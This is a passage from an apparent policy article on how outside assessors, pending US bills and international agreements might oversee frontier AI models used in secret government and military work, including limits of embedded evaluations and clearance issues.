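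In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can examine models and research that the company has never released, which the government's 30-day review before release might miss. Their independence is limited because the company invited them and agreed the terms. The cryptography episode also suggests that access to a company doesn't guarantee the public will learn what happens there. METR's staff had access to Anthropic by mid-October, around the time the company paused its cryptography research, but the public learned of the pause from a newspaper in December. METR may not have been looking at cryptography, or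 confidentiality rules may have prevented it from saying anything.

The arrangements don't by themselves give assessors access to classified work. A company can show them its own models, but only the government can grant them a clearance and decide that they need to know about a secret project. METR could test a general model that also runs on a classified network, but its access at Anthropic wouldn't let it read soldiers' requests, watch the company's engineers at the NSA or test a version trained on secret data.

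Governments could create a classified equivalent by giving clearances to assessors who don't work for the agency they inspect. Deeks suggests an expert board with access to secrets, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body inside the executive branch that has already examined facial recognition at airports. Patel supports the idea but says the existing board would need a much broader mission and more resources. It is also vulnerable to politics, and lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its Democratic members.

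### What pending laws and proposals would cover

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter for secret work:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
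- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A model that a company built for the NSA and never released might not need it.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It comes closest to reaching secret work, because government employees can obtain clearances.

None of the three is law, and the duties Transformer describes apply to developers, not to the armed forces that use their models. A Commerce Department regulator could keep a dangerous model off the market and still have no authority over a government agency's copy.

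Deeks's proposed law would regulate that military use directly. It would restrict high-risk AI in national security, require reports to Congress and ban AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons. Patel suggests that agencies publish unclassified summaries of their secret lists of high-impact AI, or that officials review the lists and release what they safely can. As a precedent, the government now publishes some surveillance court opinions with redactions, because Congress required it to review them for release. Those opinions have helped outsiders judge whether agencies followed the rules, without exposing every target.

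International proposals cover military AI even less clearly. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. The United States and China did not sign. Britain hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would include human oversight and independent checks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. Governments have not yet agreed whether the British or UN plan would apply to their armed forces.

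Talks on autonomous weapons address military AI directly, but progress has been slow. Patel writes that the United States has firmly opposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that even countries in favour of one have offered only vague commitments. She still thinks the effort is worthwhile because international rules often take decades. After the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, states took 18 years to agree on a treaty covering civil and political rights and another ten to bring it into force.
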